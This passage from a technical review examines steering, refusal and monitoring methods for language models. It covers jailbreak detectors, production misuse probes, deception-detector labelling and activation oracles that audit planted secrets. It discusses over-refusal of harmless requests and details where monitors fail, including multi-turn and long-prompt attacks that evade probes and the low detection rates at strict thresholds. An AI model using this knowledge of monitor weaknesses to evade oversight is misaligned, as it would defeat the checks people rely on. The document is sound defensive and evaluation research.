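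Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on Qwen's activations. In a plot of the two main dimensions at layer 20, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would then also affect disguised harmful ones. The plot leaves out most of the activation, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Goyal and Daumé report a similar pattern when steering models to rely on a supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training. The steered models followed relevant texts more faithfully, but irrelevant or misleading texts also distracted them more.

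Steering in the opposite direction, toward refusal, has its own side effects. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected, for each of eight models, 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They tested four steering methods on four of the models. They call this activation patching, but the methods add or scale steering vectors. To measure damage as well as repairs, they generated 29 related prompts for each failure. Nineteen kept the harmful intent but changed the wording, spelling or language. Five kept the structure of the request but gave it a harmless purpose, and five used its alarming words in a harmless question.

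The table shows three of the methods on two models. AST pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt, while CAST does so only when the prompt's activations match a pattern. AlphaSteer learns how strongly to push, under a constraint meant to protect normal use. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
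|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, unsteered | 40.1 | 98.6 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, AST | 95.6 | 66.8 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, CAST | 82.5 | 82.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, AlphaSteer | 92.5 | 94.2 | 61.6 |

With CAST, the share of harmless neighbours that Llama answered fell by 26 points, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. Such a small drop in MMLU would normally count as evidence that steering did no harm, but MMLU contains few questions that resemble harmful requests, so this kind of gate has few chances to fire by mistake.

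AlphaSteer in Qwen is the most successful case. It more than doubled the refusal of harmful prompts while losing only 4.4 points on their harmless neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points. In Mistral 7B, the same method lost less on harmless neighbours (3.4 points) but more on MMLU (10.3 points), so neither test can replace the other.

A classifier was used to label replies as refusals, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters on 92.6 per cent of a sample. Errors at that rate could obscure the smaller differences in the table but would not explain a drop of 26 points.

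### Other models and plain instructions

A control method may also depend on the model its designers developed it on. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual and needs no labels when it runs. It compares the model's next-token probabilities at the final layer with those read from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. Its designers had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

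Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 per cent and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23 to 26. Of the other eight models, five stayed the same and three, from the Qwen 2 and Llama 2 families, lost between 2 and 5 points. Da Silva and colleagues report the most accurate setting they found for each model, which if anything favours DoLa. On a second test, which asks the model to choose the true continuation of a news text, the original Llama gained 5 points, Pythia lost 3, and every other model stayed within one point of its original score.

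DoLa assumes that facts emerge gradually in the later layers, so the rise in a token's probability helps identify the truth. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers reveals little about which answer is right. They also corrected an error in the original scoring, which had treated unnormalized scores as probabilities. With the correction, DoLa's result for the original Llama on another TruthfulQA measure fell from 0.64 to 0.52. The result without DoLa was 0.41, so the method still helped that model, but by about half as much as first reported.

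A user's usual alternative to steering is a better prompt, which requires no access to the model's activations. Da Silva and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, as evidence that steering with sparse autoencoder features does worse than simple baselines such as prompting. AxBench measures how well a method gets a model to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its replies. Users can request this directly in a prompt, so the result may not extend to behaviours that are hard to describe in words. Goyal and Daumé also point out that the benchmark does not clearly measure whether steering changes anything else.

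In the earlier experiments, stating the hidden constraint in the prompt worked better than patching in GPT-OSS-20B, but telling agents not to ask unnecessary questions worked less well than gated steering. The instruction may have done worse because it applied to every request.

The studies of refusal do not settle this comparison. Goyal and Daumé compare steering methods mainly with one another and with the unsteered model, as do Canesse and colleagues. Both studies would benefit from also testing a short instruction to answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. If the instruction reduced over-refusal as much as steering without making the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, there would be little reason to steer.

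## Monitors and auditing tools in realistic use

A monitor only has to raise an alarm, while steering and patching have to produce a better answer. A signal that cannot correct a model may therefore still be useful for monitoring, as Basu and colleagues argued for their hazard probe. But laboratory tests of monitors often rely on information that is unavailable in deployment. Half of the test cases may contain bad behaviour, and the researcher may have fitted the threshold to the test cases and usually knows which behaviour to look for. Some auditing tools also need a copy of the model from before it began to misbehave.

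### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. A million cases then include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor flags 99, and 999,900 good ones, of which it flags 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, 99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

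If $b$ is the share of bad cases (the base rate), $s$ the monitor's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

This share is called precision. When bad cases are rare, it depends mainly on the ratio of $f$ to $b$. For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Raising the sensitivity from 99 to 100 per cent would leave precision almost unchanged. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. In a similar example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), the precision of one defence falls from 47.6 to 0.9 per cent when the share of interactions that are attacks falls from 1 to 0.01 per cent.

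How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Refusing a hundred harmless requests to stop one harmful one would make most services unusable, but running a second check may take few resources. If a second monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,098 alarms, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would flag 98 of the harmful requests and about 100 of the harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second monitor would not help if it made the same mistakes as the first.

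### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

A monitor usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for four detectors that use a model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks. They set each threshold to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, flagged 12 to 27 per cent of the real users' prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe flagged 12 to 20 per cent.

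Setting the thresholds on other real-user prompts brought the false alarm rate back down to about the 5 per cent target, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The linear probe's average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 95.4 to 70.5 per cent in Llama 2 and from 76.5 to 40.3 per cent in Vicuna.

A stricter limit of 1 per cent lowered detection much further. The table shows average results over the twelve kinds of attack, with thresholds set on real-user prompts.

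| Detector and model | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, Llama 3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| MTK, Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe, Llama 2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |

In Llama 3, MTK has the higher AUROC, but the probe catches more than twice as many attacks at the stricter limit (41.6 per cent). No internal detector in any of the four models caught a higher percentage at that limit.

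A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every attack at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose every attack scores above 92 per cent of harmless prompts and below the other 8 per cent. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 5 per cent false alarms misses every attack. MTK came close to this for one kind of attack in Llama 3, with an AUROC of 0.918 and a detection rate of 0.2 per cent. In Llama 2, its detection of the same attack rose from 11 to 100 per cent when the false-alarm rate went from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent. A researcher who set the threshold after seeing the test attacks could report either 11 or 100 per cent detection.

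Tehabsim and colleagues avoided one such choice by selecting the probe's layer using its training prompts rather than the test attacks. They also reran MTK with about 50 random seeds per model. The seed in MTK's released settings gave the highest average AUROC in three models and the second highest in the fourth, which would be very unlikely for seeds picked at random. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's designers chose the seeds, but they recommend reporting results over many seeds.

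### Probes built for live services

Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes read the activations at every token of the user's prompt, from a layer about halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model judge the prompt.

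Kramár and colleagues set each threshold to minimize a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about security. They deliberately made the test prompts different from the validation prompts. For example, the ordinary requests were about coding in the test but not in validation. The table gives some of the error rates as percentages.

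| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.05 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

On short prompts, the simple linear probe looks only moderately worse than the others. On prompts close to a million tokens long, averaging over so much text hid the harmful part. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score, which largely solved the problem even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Attacks that develop over several turns remained difficult for every accurate classifier.

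If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3 per cent of the selected probe's alarms on short prompts would be correct, by the base-rate formula. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, which accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends the other requests to a language model. When the cascade sent about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. One cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. They disclose that they plotted the trade-off between cost and error by varying thresholds on the test data, which they consider harmless because they varied only one parameter.

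They also measured how much choosing a seed on the test data could have inflated their results. They trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Across ten designs, this lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a median seed. Choosing the seed on the test data, which they call the oracle choice, would have lowered it by 2.1 points. Selecting on validation error achieved just over a third of the oracle's gain, and some of the remainder is probably luck, since the oracle picks the best of 100 test results.

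Anthropic has built a similar system for its Claude models to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports figures from live traffic. The system's probe reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model processes the conversation and writes its reply. If a running average of the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores.

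In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which its decisions did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that checks every exchange. In separate tests, combining the two scores also improved accuracy, probably because the probe and the second classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers of the second type did.

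The 0.05 per cent flag rate includes correct alarms, so the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than that. If one exchange in 10,000 were truly harmful, at most one alarm in five would be correct, even if the system caught every harmful exchange. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Cunningham and colleagues studied that separately by having people try to defeat the system, and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

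Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their earlier systems to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, but on Anthropic's live traffic the systems flagged 0.073 and 0.038 per cent. Even a threshold based on real conversations can therefore miss its target by a factor of more than two, though here the result was fewer refusals. They also disclose that, in one comparison of combined classifiers, they chose the weights using the test attacks. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this choice can have added little.

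### The shortage of true labels for deception

Experts can tell whether a request asks for help with an attack by reading it, but deciding whether a model is deceiving someone is much harder because a false statement may be a mistake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

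One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a trained response. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may be responding only to the name, without trying to make her believe anything. Role-play is another difficulty. In one test, the prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, with a security breach to hide from the President. The model denied the breach, but it also described its posture and facial expression, so it may have been writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity so firmly that they doubt it was lying.

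A common solution is to label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning reveals an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this useful for current models. But this method labels deceptive responses as honest when the written reasoning doesn't reveal the intention, so a detector could pass the test just by recognising explicit talk about deceiving someone.

Researchers also use the instruction as the label, counting a response as deceptive if the prompt told the model to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often this label matches whether the model actually lied. If half of the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, the rate of agreement is

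$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

where $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of responses that are lies under each instruction. If a model lies 10 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 60 per cent when told to deceive, the two agree in 75 per cent of cases. A probe that recognises the instruction perfectly would then score 100 per cent on the researcher's labels but only 75 per cent at detecting lies. In the paper's own experiments, such probes did not rank actual lies consistently.

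*AgentDecept* (2026) uses a judge's labels of AI agents' behaviour. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of positive cases when the threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it was set to flag 1 per cent. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM inferred from the text. It could still be a useful monitor, but its results are not evidence about Gemini's internal states.

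A test may also assume that the auditor knows which kind of deception to expect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 16 probes, each designed for a different kind, with a "post-hoc oracle" that picks the best probe for each dataset after testing. When the best probe was chosen using only half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. Chance therefore explains only part of the oracle's advantage, but an auditor would need labelled examples from the same source to use it.

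### Activation oracles and planted secrets

Planting a secret in a model avoids the shortage of labels, because the experimenter knows exactly what an auditor should find. Most tests of activation oracles work this way. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. If $v$ is an activation from that model, the oracle adds it to its own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in the question:

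$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

This is the same addition as in steering, with $v$ rescaled to the length of $h$. *Activation Oracles* describes training the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions given to the model, answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation was recorded.

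The main tests used models fine-tuned after the oracle was trained. For example, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. But the oracle was asked some version of "What is the secret word?", and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know that there was a word to ask about.

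Knowing the possible answers helps even more. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* repeated the secret-word test with four oracles. In one version, the oracle answered freely 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. In the other, the experimenter supplied 20 candidate words and compared the probabilities the oracle gave them. The AUROC measures how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

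| Model | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, with list | AUROC, free answer | AUROC, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The list is privileged information unless an auditor can narrow down the possibilities another way. The gain still shows that the activations let the oracle identify more words than it wrote in its free answers, because no method could exceed 5 per cent without the activations. When there was no list, agreement between free answers was a useful guide, but the oracle's numerical confidence ratings were not. The Gemma 2 oracle answered "100" almost every time.

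For three of the four oracles, the experimenters also chose the layer by its accuracy on the secret-word task. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41 per cent at three quarters of the model's depth and 6 per cent at half depth. An auditor without known secrets to test on could easily choose the wrong layer.

Scoring can overstate a tool's success in another way when the experimenter knows the answer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a related tool that describes how a model's activations changed during fine-tuning. The paper also counted how often each word appeared in the descriptions of models trained on other words. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of these descriptions, so its appearance in the description of the model trained on "book" is weak evidence that the tool succeeded.

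### The clean reference model

In tests of activation oracles, researchers usually train the oracle on the original model, before anyone plants the secret. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested what happens when no clean model is available. They used versions of the small model OLMo-2-1B that had learned either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines, and trained one oracle on a model with each behaviour. Each oracle was worse at detecting the behaviour its own base model had, but detected the other behaviour about as well as an oracle trained on a clean model, so the training had not damaged the oracles in general.

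Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, had found a similar blind spot in July. They planted one of five secret words in versions of Qwen3-8B. For models trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the clean model named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same word. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon". For models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

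Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything present in all its training activations, because none of the training answers depend on it. Bersia and Gaintseva's results fit this explanation. A probe could identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answer, which indicates that training had reduced the information's effect.

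Whether a clean reference model is privileged information depends on who is auditing and how the behaviour arose. A developer who fine-tunes a model still has the earlier version and can use it to look for behaviours that the fine-tuning introduced. An outside auditor may have only the finished model, and if a behaviour arose gradually during pretraining, there may be no clean version. Fornasiere and colleagues tested the worst case, in which the oracle's base model fully showed the behaviour. They leave open how well an oracle trained on an early, partly affected version would work.

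### Reading activations or reconstructing the text

An oracle might also use the activations only to reconstruct the nearby text, then answer as any reader of that text could, which is called text inversion. Text inversion cannot explain success in the secret-word tests, because the text never contains the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct control in which three models with different secrets processed identical text, and a tool that describes activations in words gave a different answer for each model.

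The problem is harder to rule out when an auditor wants to understand a model's ordinary reasoning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) test whether an oracle's answers differ meaningfully when the activations come from the same words in different earlier contexts. Their improved training raised scores on this test. In an early experiment, however, they trained a model on the same tasks using the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence. If it held across all tasks, oracles could still help researchers study what a particular activation contains or compare two models, but as monitors they would have no advantage over reading the text.

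Thresholds are a problem here too. On a test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, an earlier oracle was right only 50 per cent of the time, but its AUROC was 0.83. It usually answered "no", but it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC for yes/no questions. AUROC is a reasonable measure of the information in the output, but an auditor who has to make a decision needs a better threshold, and finding one normally takes labelled examples.

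Auditors can reduce false answers without using labels by asking the oracle the same question several times and accepting an answer only when most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, requiring 80 per cent agreement among ten answers raised accuracy from 47 to 94 per cent, but only 19 per cent of cases met that threshold. But agreement does not show where an answer came from. Anthropic, several of whose researchers helped develop activation oracles, warns that an oracle may combine clues into a conclusion that the examined model never reached, such as that a user is Irish.

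When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks, the oracles often matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe also takes much less compute to run, so it is the better choice when an auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Oracles are mainly attractive because they can answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe. In that situation, the auditor also has no candidate answers and no labelled cases for choosing a layer or checking the result.

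## Evaluation and reporting rules

An internal estimate can be accurate and still lead to a poor decision. Erramilli's *ObserverBench* measures accuracy and decisions separately, and divides each method into three parts. The observer estimates something from the model, such as how risky a request is. The controller uses the estimate to choose an action. The intervention is that action, such as blocking the request or switching off part of the model. When a method fails, this division helps show whether the estimate was wrong or the controller used it badly.

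### Accurate estimates and poor decisions

Every test in ObserverBench has a task card, which defines the problem before anyone compares observers. The card specifies what the observer should estimate, what it may read, which actions are allowed, how the controller chooses among them and the penalty for each mistake. It also sets the test cases and the conditions, such as how common attacks are and how many requests the controller may stop.

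In one task, an assistant receives requests such as reading or deleting a file, and half of the 768 test requests exceed the user's permission. The controller blocks the 10 per cent of requests with the highest scores and sends the next 10 per cent for review, so it must let most violations through. An unauthorized deletion counts as a larger loss than an unauthorized read. The table shows the average loss, which is lower when the controller prevents more harm.

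| Basis of the score | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None (allow every request) | 5.010 |
| Requested action only | 3.176 |
| Activation probe | 3.334 |
| Activation probe × severity | 2.155 |
| Model's own answer × severity | 1.744 |
| Correct label and severity (oracle) | 1.740 |

The activation probe had an AUROC of 1.000, so every request it stopped was a real violation. But it did not rank deletions above reads, and it did slightly worse than a monitor without information about the user's permission. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the action lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but reduced the loss by about a third.

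Recovery in this table depends on the baseline. Erramilli reports that the probe with severity closed 71 per cent of the gap between the action-only monitor and the oracle. The probe closed 87 per cent of the gap between allowing every request and the oracle. A paper that reports recovery should therefore name both the baseline and the oracle.

Erramilli added the score based on the model's own answer after seeing the other results, so it is weaker evidence. The score nearly matched the oracle, which suggests that this task didn't need a probe. Erramilli recommends checking whether the model's output or the input text already contains the signal before crediting the activations.

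Another task required choosing which attention heads to switch off in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the goal was to reduce its preference for the right name by a set amount $t$. If switching off a set of heads $m$ reduces the preference by $Y_i(m)$ on prompt $i$, the loss is

$$R_t(m) = \mathbb{E}_i\,\lvert Y_i(m) - t\rvert.$$

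Suppose $t$ is 1. A set that reduces the preference by 1 on every prompt has a loss of 0. A set that leaves it unchanged on half the prompts and reduces it by 2 on the others has the same average effect but a loss of 1.

An observer that predicts only the average cannot distinguish these two sets. Allowing for interactions between groups of heads reduced the error in the predicted averages from 0.486 to 0.395, but the loss of the chosen sets fell only from 1.016 to 1.015. In a later test with $t = 1$, the sets chosen by an observer trained to predict the loss itself had a loss of 0.891, compared with 1.093 for one that predicted the average. Switching off nothing gives a loss of exactly 1, so choosing by the predicted average was worse than doing nothing. When $t$ was 0.5, even the better observer's choices had a loss 46 per cent higher than doing nothing. Any test of an intervention should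 therefore include doing nothing as an option.

An audit found that an earlier version of the experiment's metric accidentally let the observer use the outcomes to choose a different set of heads for each prompt, which would have made the observer an oracle. Erramilli corrected the metric before looking at the validation or test results.

An estimate of an intervention's effect should pass a test at the strength that a user would apply. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) estimated the effects of components from gradients, which describe very small changes. At a larger intervention size, these estimates explained about 82 per cent of the variation in held-out effects. A single scaling factor, fitted on a few trials of that size, raised this to 96 per cent.

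### Leakage types and criteria for steering

ObserverBench exposes privileged information by requiring a list of what each observer reads. In one table, Erramilli marks the oracle's score "evaluator only", a label other papers could easily adopt. The framework still allows filtering by the correct answer. In a copying task, Erramilli kept only the 85 per cent of prompts where the unedited model already preferred the right answer by a clear margin. Erramilli discloses this, but a user who doesn't know the right answers could not filter new prompts this way. ObserverBench also does not test whether an intervention works for the claimed reason, so a claim about mechanism needs further controls, such as the matched directions in SteerCheck.

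Leakage research covers some of the same problems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the published version of their earlier survey, which lowered the number of affected papers from 329 to 294. Four types come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, processing both sets together, selecting features on both, and leaving duplicates across them. A fifth is the use of illegitimate features, meaning information that would be missing in real use. In the other three, the test data does not match the claim because it predates the training data, depends on it (as when both include the same patients), or leaves out part of the relevant population.

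This classification covers all six places where privileged information can enter an interpretability experiment. Choosing a layer or strength by its test results is feature selection on test data. Scoring only the questions that a model originally failed is sampling bias. The other four count as illegitimate features: a direction built from the test answer, a donor matched to that answer, a gate that uses it, and a clean reference run that users would not have.

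Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the claim, and Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify their choice of features using knowledge of the field. A gold label can be legitimate in an experiment on what a model's activations can do but illegitimate in a test of a tool for correcting new answers. The classification does not distinguish a label used to choose one layer for a whole test from a label used to determine each answer, although these uses can have very different effects. It was designed for prediction, so it does not cover correct answers that an intervention makes wrong, or whether random noise would have worked as well as the intervention.

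*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) proposes that evaluations of steering should use open-ended prompts like those in real use, measure the probabilities of outputs as well as the text, allow comparison across behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

One of their examples shows why the prompt format matters. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward accepting changes to its programming and asked whether it would authorize a more formal tone. The model chose to authorize the change when given two lettered options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. On a multiple-choice test alone, this steering would have looked like a success.

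Pres and colleagues' main measure uses 50 open-ended prompts per dataset, each with one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that does not. It records separately how much steering raises the probability of the wanted text and lowers that of the unwanted text. Steering toward short-sighted choices made both the wanted and the unwanted continuations less likely, which a single score could have hidden. They acknowledge that the measure does not test what the steered model would write itself, because GPT-4 wrote the continuations.

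None of the four requirements rules out using the correct answer, so a direction built separately for each test question from its gold label could meet all of them. The measure also scores only the 25, 50 or 75 per cent of continuations where the unsteered model's preferences are furthest from the goal. This is a reasonable way to find room for improvement, but it leaves out the cases where the model already does best and has the most room to get worse.

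### A reporting card

The card below, written for this report, combines these proposals with the controls described in earlier sections. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested whether it improves papers. The last column applies the card to the directions that Mehrafarin and Konstas built from chains of thought. All scores are percentages, and an empty cell marks something they did not measure.

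| Item | What to report | Chain-of-thought directions |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | What the method reads when someone builds it, chooses its settings and runs it | To build: each question's chain and gold label. To run: the finished direction |
| Data | Which inputs served for fitting, selection and testing | The same questions for all three |
| Oracle result | Score with privileged information, and the options it chose from | Llama 85, Qwen 86, with the best of three weights for the failed mean |
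| Label-free result | Score on the same inputs without their gold labels | Direction predicted from the prompt: no gain |
| Recovery | Label-free lift divided by oracle lift, with an interval | About 0, without an interval |
| Source control | Result when the source is a wrong answer, or random if no wrong answer is suitable | |
| Damage | Right answers made wrong, and harm to other text | At most 15 (Llama) and 14 (Qwen) of every 100 questions |
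| Prompting baseline | Score of a plain instruction, at similar cost if possible | Direct answer: 46 and 52. Chain of thought: 69 and 77 |
| Claim supported | One sentence that the rows above justify | For most of these questions, some direction leads the model to the right answer |

The damage figures are upper limits inferred from the overall scores. Llama answered 15 per cent of questions incorrectly with the directions applied, so the directions can have turned right answers wrong on at most 15 per cent of questions. The actual share may be much smaller. Counting the answers the directions corrected and those they made wrong would measure the damage directly.

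The source control row is empty because Mehrafarin and Konstas did not build directions toward chosen wrong answers, and their failed-state control cannot replace that test. The row matters most when nearly all of a model's mistakes are the same wrong answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that usually answered "entailment" when they failed to label contradictory sentence pairs as "contradiction". A vector computed by subtracting failures from successes then mostly captures the difference between those two labels. Balancing the labels in both groups before subtracting can reduce this problem.

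The information row should include when and where a method intervenes. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) first tests steering at the points where a model proposes an answer. The paper notes that these positions aren't known in advance during normal use, so it also tests steering without them, in one version by waiting until the model has written 5,000 tokens. The card should include both kinds of result, because the position can be privileged even when the steering vector is not.

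For the data row, it is best to choose settings on one set of inputs and test them unchanged on another, as Tai did. Even without such a split, the directions show that a working change exists for each question, but a claim about new questions would require the split.

Comparing steering with prompting can change the conclusion of an evaluation. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports how well several methods made Mistral-7B reason step by step in different languages, using a score that combines success with relevance. A prompt averaged 98.3, the best steering method 94.4 and ordinary CAA vectors 77.9. For stopping the model from reasoning, prompting averaged only 60.9, but CAA scored 20.9.

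Mehrafarin and Konstas compare their directions with a direct prompt, which produces far fewer tokens than the directions do, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which produces about ten times as many. A prompt asking for a few short steps would be a closer comparison. Even so, with the directions, Llama correctly answered 64 per cent of the questions that both prompts got wrong, and Qwen 70 per cent. The gold labels could have contributed to those successes, so these results do not show that the directions would beat a better prompt on new questions.

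They write that their interventions "are not intended for deployment", which is consistent with the completed card. The empty control row would matter more if they claimed that the directions restore a computation on every task, but it does not affect their narrower claim that the directions exist.

For a monitor, the damage row should include the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs and the share of alarms that would be correct at the expected base rate. The data row should also list the inputs used to set the threshold.

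### The burden on exploratory work

Researchers often don't know at the start which comparison will matter, and a long list of requirements could discourage them from publishing early results. Some of the requirements also take a lot of resources to meet. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) calculates how using fresh test data reduces the number of comparisons a team can make when it checks whether an updated model is better than the one it had selected. With 256 new evaluations, the team can make 256 comparisons if it reuses the old model's saved results, but only 128 if it runs both models on new questions.

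Reusing the old questions can be acceptable in that situation. The team selected the old model because it scored well on them, so its saved score is probably too high, which makes the update's test harder to pass. In steering experiments, the bias usually favors the new method, because scores on the questions used to choose a layer exaggerate its benefit.

Fixing the rules in advance can also halt an experiment. In the copying task, Erramilli would study Qwen2.5-7B's attention heads only if the model chose the right answer from three candidates on at least 95 per cent of prompts. It reached 92.97 per cent, so Erramilli stopped and began again with new prompts.

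The card reduces this burden because it limits a paper's claims without limiting what a researcher may try. An exploratory study can leave several rows empty and still publish an oracle result as evidence about a mechanism. Most of the other rows require facts that the researcher already has, such as which questions were used to choose the layer. The controls take more work, but some would add little work to an existing experiment. Mehrafarin and Konstas's method already requires a patched run for every token of the chain. Anyone who saved the answers from those runs could build the wrong-answer control by sorting the same states again, provided enough of them had produced the chosen option. Testing the control would then take one more run per question.

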